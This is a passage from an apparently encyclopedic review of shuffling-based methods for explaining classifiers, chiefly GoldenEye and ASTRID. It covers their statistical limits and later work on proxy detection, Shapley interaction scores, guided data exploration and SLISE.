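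The strangest result comes from kr-vs-kp, a dataset of 3,196 chess endgames with 36 attributes, where the SVM was more accurate when trained on shuffled data than on the original data. ASTRID returned 33 groups for the SVM, one of four attributes and 32 singletons. In the workshop paper, the SVM's accuracy was 0.917 when trained on the original data, and the interval for the shuffled data ran from 0.922 to 0.924. On a test set of 799 rows, the difference is four or five correct predictions. Both versions of the earlier paper give a p-value of 1.00.

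The grouping passes because ASTRID tests only for a loss of accuracy. But if the grouping were correct, the original table would be statistically like the shuffled ones, and its accuracy would rarely fall outside the interval at either end. A two-sided test would reject this grouping. Shuffling may have removed combinations that misled the SVM at its default settings, in which case the original data contained dependencies that the grouping leaves out.

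The random forest reached an accuracy of 0.982 on the original data, and ASTRID kept 21 of the 36 attributes together. The data evidently contain structure that the SVM did not use, so the SVM's group of four describes what that classifier needed to reach 92% rather than the structure of chess endgames.

### What the significance test controls

In the 2016 paper, Henelius and colleagues say only that when a grouping passes the test, they cannot rule out that the data come from the factorized distribution. The workshop paper concludes that the factorization "correctly captures the structure of the data". The test does not support this stronger claim, because naïve Bayes gave the all-singleton grouping a p-value of 1.00 on data where a₁ and a₂ were strongly dependent.

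The 5% level limits how often the test rejects a correct grouping that the analyst chose in advance, but not how often an incorrect grouping passes. With few rows, accuracy varies a lot by chance, so real interactions are harder to detect and finer groupings pass. A smaller dataset can therefore appear to have fewer interactions.

Testing many groupings in one search adds to the problem. With 36 attributes, ASTRID tests 35 groupings and keeps the finest one that passes, so any grouping that is too fine could pass by mistake. The usual corrections for multiple tests would make this worse because they make it harder to reject a grouping. Dividing 0.05 by 35 gives a threshold of about 0.0014, but the smallest possible p-value with 250 copies is 1/251, or about 0.004, so ASTRID would never reject a grouping and would always return singletons. The search also chooses its groupings with the same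 training rows as the significance test, although the test rows are different.

Results also vary between runs, as the authors warn. The three sets of published results give these numbers of groups:

| Dataset and classifier | Attributes | First version, 2016 | Revision, March 2017 | Workshop paper, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit-a, SVM | 15 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| segment, SVM | 18 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
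| vehicle, SVM | 18 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| kr-vs-kp, SVM | 36 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| kr-vs-kp, random forest | 36 | 13 | 12 | 16 |

The original accuracies in these rows agree to two decimals across all three, which suggests that random shuffling caused much of the variation, though the workshop paper's slightly different rule may also have contributed. For credit-a, the change affects how the groups can be interpreted, because the first version had a group of four and a group of three, but the revision had only a group of four, with a p-value of 0.056. An analyst could run ASTRID several times and count how often each pair of attributes is grouped together, but this would require tens of thousands more trainings on a wide table.

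Henelius and colleagues point out that a statistically significant loss in accuracy may also be too small to matter. In the first version's credit-a results, average accuracy fell only from 0.86 with two groups to 0.82 with 15 singletons.

### Dependence without a combined effect

Like GoldenEye, ASTRID can group attributes whose effects on the score are purely additive, even with unlimited data and the best possible classifier.

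Suppose two equally common classes each follow a normal distribution over x₁ and x₂. Both attributes have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each class. The means are (0, 0) in class 0 and (2, 0) in class 1. The best classifier predicts class 1 when

x₁ − 0.8x₂ > 1.

This rule is linear, so raising x₁ by one unit adds the same amount to the score regardless of x₂. But x₂ is useless without x₁, because it has the same distribution in both classes. Combined with x₁, it helps because a high x₂ usually comes with an x₁ that is high for its class, and subtracting 0.8x₂ corrects for that. The correction reduces the standard deviation of the score within each class from 1 to 0.6, while the class means stay 2 apart. The accuracy is therefore Φ(1/0.6), or about 95%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

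Shuffling x₁ and x₂ separately within each class removes the correlation from the training data. The best rule for the shuffled data ignores x₂ and predicts class 1 when x₁ > 1. On intact test rows, its accuracy is Φ(1), or about 84%. Given enough data, ASTRID will reject the separation and group the two attributes, even though their effects are additive.

This answer is right under the authors' definition of an interaction as dependence within classes. The applications could confuse readers, because the workshop paper proposes ASTRID for studying interactions between drugs and between genes, and compares it with regression models whose interaction terms represent non-additive effects.

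If all attributes are independent within each class, the logarithm of the odds between two classes is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. A non-additive effect on the log odds therefore requires some attributes to be dependent within at least one class, though attributes can be dependent without producing such an effect.

ASTRID also does not always group attributes that are dependent within classes. It responds to dependence only when removing it makes the learning algorithm produce a less accurate classifier. If the mean of class 1 moves to (2, 2) and everything else stays the same, the best rule is x₁ + x₂ > 2 both before and after shuffling, with an accuracy of about 85% on intact rows. Because shuffling does not lower the accuracy, ASTRID would usually report two singletons, despite the correlation of 0.8.

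## Reception and later work, 2016–2026

The most specific criticism of GoldenEye is that it cannot detect proxies, which are attributes that carry another attribute's information. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) reached this conclusion in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* after running the GoldenEye software alongside their own auditing method. They illustrate the danger with redlining. A lender may leave race out of a loan decision but use postal codes, which are closely linked to race in a segregated city. Shuffling the race column then changes no decisions, although race still affects them indirectly.

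### Direct use and indirect influence

Adler and colleagues also keep the classifier fixed, but they change different columns. To measure the influence of race, their method adjusts each of the other columns so that it no longer predicts race, then measures how much the classifier's performance changes. Suppose the table contains incomes for two racial groups. The method replaces an income at the 80th percentile of its own group with the midpoint between the two groups' 80th percentiles, and does the same at every other percentile. Both groups then have the same distribution of incomes, and the order within each group is unchanged. With more than two groups, the method uses the median instead of the midpoint.

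Their synthetic test has 6,000 rows in two equal classes. Attribute A is the row number, B is 2A, and C is −A, so each of the three determines the other two. The remaining attributes are a random column and a constant. The scores are fidelities, so a low score means a large influence.

| Attribute | Decision tree: GoldenEye | Decision tree: Adler and colleagues | SVM: GoldenEye | SVM: Adler and colleagues |
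|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The decision tree contains a single test, on A. GoldenEye's scores reflect this, but the other method also gives B and C a large influence because they carry the same information as A.

The scores in the GoldenEye columns must come from shuffling one attribute across the whole table. The tree separates the classes with one cut-off on A, so shuffling A within a class would not change any predictions. Shuffling it across the table brings in a value from the other class half the time, which gives a fidelity of 0.50. The SVM's scores fit the same explanation. Suppose it weights the three copies equally after scaling each to run from 0 to 1. If *u* is a row's position on that scale and *v* is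 the shuffled value of one copy, the prediction depends on whether 2*u* + *v* exceeds 1.5. One prediction in eight then changes, which gives a fidelity of 0.875, and the reported scores are 0.87, 0.87 and 0.88.

The comparison therefore tested only GoldenEye's scores for single attributes, which amount to permutation importance, and not its groupings. The groupings would not have revealed the proxies either. Shuffling A, B and C separately within each class changes none of the tree's predictions, so GoldenEye would not group them. ASTRID would also return singletons, because a tree trained on the shuffled rows could still find a cut-off between the classes.

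Adler and colleagues repeated the comparison on census data, using a decision tree that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The table records education twice, as a category and as a number. GoldenEye gave the two columns fidelities of 0.98 and 0.92, while the other method gave both 0.65. GoldenEye gave race and sex fidelities of 1.00 each, while the other method gave them 0.92 and 0.87. Shuffling either column changed almost no predictions, but removing its information from the rest of the table changed 8% for race and 13% for sex.

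Proxies do not explain all the differences, however. The largest gap is for capital gains, where GoldenEye gives 0.94 and the other method gives 0.56. The remaining attributes predict capital gains poorly; two prediction models scored 0.16 and 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. One possible cause of the gap is that the median counts each range of capital gains equally, however few people are in it, so a few unusual people could shift everyone else's data.

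A defender of GoldenEye can reply that direct use and indirect influence are different questions. Adler and colleagues largely grant this, writing that GoldenEye correctly identifies A as the only attribute the tree uses directly. An engineer who wants to know whether the tree will still work if the sensor for B breaks needs the direct answer, and a score of 0.53 would mislead them. But high fidelity under shuffling gives false reassurance to a regulator who wants to know whether loan decisions depend on race.

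The indirect method adjusts the other columns one at a time, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot guarantee the removal of all influence. Suppose A and B are random bits, and a protected attribute is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither A nor B predicts the attribute alone, so the method leaves both columns unchanged. A classifier that applies exclusive-or to A and B would still recover the attribute exactly. GoldenEye would group A and B but would not connect the group with the protected attribute.

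### From shuffling to interaction scores

Also in 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick published quantitative input influence, a family of measures of how much inputs affect a classifier's output. Adler and colleagues describe it as a generalization of the idea behind GoldenEye. Both approaches replace some input values with random draws and observe the output. GoldenEye draws from rows of the same class and counts unchanged labels. Quantitative input influence lets the analyst choose where the draws come from and what to measure, such as one applicant's chance of a loan or the difference in outcomes between two groups.

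Some of these measures can detect proxies. On the census data, with a different classifier, Datta and colleagues found that marital status and family relationship were both proxies for sex. But their influence scores differed widely. Marital status ranked first, relationship third with less than half that score, and sex ninth with less than half the score of relationship. Adler and colleagues object that such a ranking does not account for the influence that the proxies share.

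Datta and colleagues also linked influence to game theory. The best-known game-theoretic measure of influence is the Shapley value, which is the average contribution an attribute makes when attributes are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. Shapley interaction scores extend this to pairs by measuring how much more two attributes contribute together than separately, averaged over the sets of other attributes that may already be present.

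Papapetrou's four-attribute table, where the class is 1 if A differs from B or if C is 1, shows how such scores differ from a grouping. Let v(S) be the fidelity when the attributes in S stay in place and every other column is shuffled separately across the whole table. If neither C nor D stays in place, the interaction between A and B is

v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = 0.75 − 0.625 − 0.625 + 0.625 = 0.125.

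If C stays in place, it is

v(A, B, C) − v(A, C) − v(B, C) + v(C) = 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.75 = 0.25.

D makes no difference, and the two cases have equal weight, so the score for A and B is 0.1875. The same calculation gives 0.0625 for A and C, 0.0625 for B and C, and 0 for any pair that includes D.

GoldenEye's result for this table was {A, B}, {C}. The scores also show A and B as the strongest pair, but they include a weaker interaction with C, because A and B matter only when C is 0. A grouping cannot show this weaker interaction, since C must be either in the group with A and B or outside it. However, a grouping of 36 attributes is a short list, while scoring them in pairs produces 630 scores.

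| | GoldenEye | ASTRID | Shapley interaction scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One grouping | One grouping that passed a significance test | A score for each pair |
| Trains new classifiers | No | Yes | Not in this version |
| Work for 36 attributes | At most 665 splits in the first pass | 701 evaluations with 100 trainings each, plus the final tests | About 69 billion subsets for an exact answer |

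In practice, analysts estimate Shapley interaction scores from a sample of the attribute subsets, which introduces sampling error. The scores also depend on which output the analyst measures. If that output is a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and the replacement values are drawn independently, every interaction score is zero, but GoldenEye and ASTRID can both still group attributes in such a model. Shapley interaction scores also rely on replaced values, but they come from cooperative game theory, not from GoldenEye.

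### Classification, citations and software

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, classified GoldenEye as a model-agnostic method for tabular data that explains a whole model through the importance of its features. Their summary table lists GoldenEye's code and datasets as available and does not include ASTRID.

GoldenEye fits this category awkwardly. Guidotti and colleagues define explaining a whole model as building an understandable model that imitates the black box, and fidelity as how well it does so. GoldenEye produces a grouping of attributes, which cannot make predictions, and its fidelity compares the black box with itself on shuffled data. It arguably belongs in the survey's separate "inspection" category, for methods that show how a black box behaves without imitating it. That category includes the methods of Adler and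 Datta, and a 2004 method by Giles Hooker that draws a network of the non-additive interactions in a model.

In their paper on classifiers that disagree, Zeev-Ben-Mordehai and colleagues cite GoldenEye and GoldenEye++ as ways to show both the importance of features and their interactions.

GoldenEye has a Python implementation as well as the original one in R. Adler and colleagues independently used the software as a benchmark for another method. Their comparison does not show that GoldenEye helped anyone make a medical or business decision.

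### Constrained shuffling for data exploration

In *Human-Guided Data Exploration* (2018), Henelius, Oikarinen and Puolamäki use constrained shuffling to help people explore data without a classifier. They treat a shuffled table as a model of what the user knows. At first the computer shuffles every column separately, as if the user knew nothing about how the columns are related. It then displays the scatterplot in which the real data differ most from the shuffled data. Once the user has seen a relation, the computer preserves it in later shuffles.

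Their small example has ten rows and four correlated attributes, A to D. The first plot shows A against D, and from then on those two columns move together. The next plots show B against D and C against D, and the user can then infer the remaining correlations.

The user can also ask a specific question, such as how C and D are related. The computer then compares shuffles that keep C and D together with shuffles that separate them. If the user already knows that A and D are correlated, the most informative plot may be A against C, because a correlation between A and C implies one between C and D.

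The shuffle follows the same formula as GoldenEye's, but its constraints are "tiles", each consisting of a set of rows and a set of columns. Within a tile, values stay among the chosen rows, and the columns move together. GoldenEye's shuffle is the special case with one tile for each combination of a class and a group. Tiles can also preserve a relation in only some rows. For example, two attributes might move together among women but separately among men.

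Puolamäki, Oikarinen and Henelius (2019), in *Guided Visual Exploration of Relations in Data Sets*, applied the approach to 3,000 accidents described by 17 variables. The first plot separated accidents on the way to work from accidents at the workplace, which was unsurprising because several variables about the work itself were missing for commuters. After the user marked that cluster as known, the next plot showed other groups, including one of workplace accidents that mainly involved women over 19 and led to 31–90 days of absence.

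The 2019 paper cites neither GoldenEye nor ASTRID, although it shares mathematics and authors with them. It proposes an extension to classifiers as future work. It also leaves open how to test whether a pattern that a user sees is statistically significant, the problem ASTRID addressed for groupings.

### Explanations from real data

The authors' next method for classifiers, SLISE, avoids shuffling altogether. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining any black box model using real data*, use it to explain one prediction at a time. SLISE looks for a linear model that gives the same output as the black box for the row in question and approximately the same output for as many other real rows as possible. It chooses the coefficients α that minimize

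Σ (rᵢ²/n − ε²) + a penalty on large coefficients,

where n is the number of rows, rᵢ is the difference between the two models' outputs on row i, and the sum includes only rows where that difference is at most ε. Each such row lowers the total, so the method favours explanations that cover many rows. The analyst chooses ε, and a larger value gives a more general but less exact explanation.

SLISE needs only the black box's predictions for existing rows. Björklund and colleagues show why this matters using data that lie along two parallel lines. Two classifiers can make the same predictions on both lines but different ones in the empty space between them. An explanation based on artificial points from that space may describe the classifier accurately, but only for inputs that never occur.

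Björklund and colleagues direct this criticism at LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain single predictions with artificial inputs. They mention GoldenEye and the 2017 ASTRID paper only as examples of methods that explain a whole model. Their argument also applies to GoldenEye, which can give different results for two classifiers that agree on every real row. It applies less directly to ASTRID, which measures accuracy on real rows.

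In one of their tests, a neural network had to tell whether a quark or a gluon had produced a spray of particles in a simulated collision. Random changes to these data can break physical laws such as the conservation of energy. The researchers altered the pixels that each explanation ranked as most important and measured how much the prediction changed. SLISE was the only method that consistently found the right pixels in images of the sprays. The researchers acknowledge that the altered inputs are artificial, so the test does not purely measure behaviour on real data. SLISE's explanations varied more between runs on two datasets that had few rows relative to their number of attributes.

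SLISE cannot replace GoldenEye, because a linear explanation cannot show that two attributes work together. For example, when the exclusive-or of A and B is explained at the row (0, 0), the linear models A + B, A − B and B − A each match the output on three of the four possible rows. The models differ on whether A and B raise or lower the output, and none shows that each attribute's effect depends on the other.

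Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki (2022), in *SLISEMAP*, partly overcame this limitation by fitting a linear model to every row and placing rows with similar models close together on a map. They cite GoldenEye and ASTRID (2017) as methods for finding interactions between features. In their first example, the black box returns the largest of three attributes and ignores a fourth. The map shows three clusters, and in each cluster the output equals one of the three attributes. For a classifier built on the same rule, a grouping could show at most that the three attributes belong together, whereas the map also shows which attribute matters for which rows.
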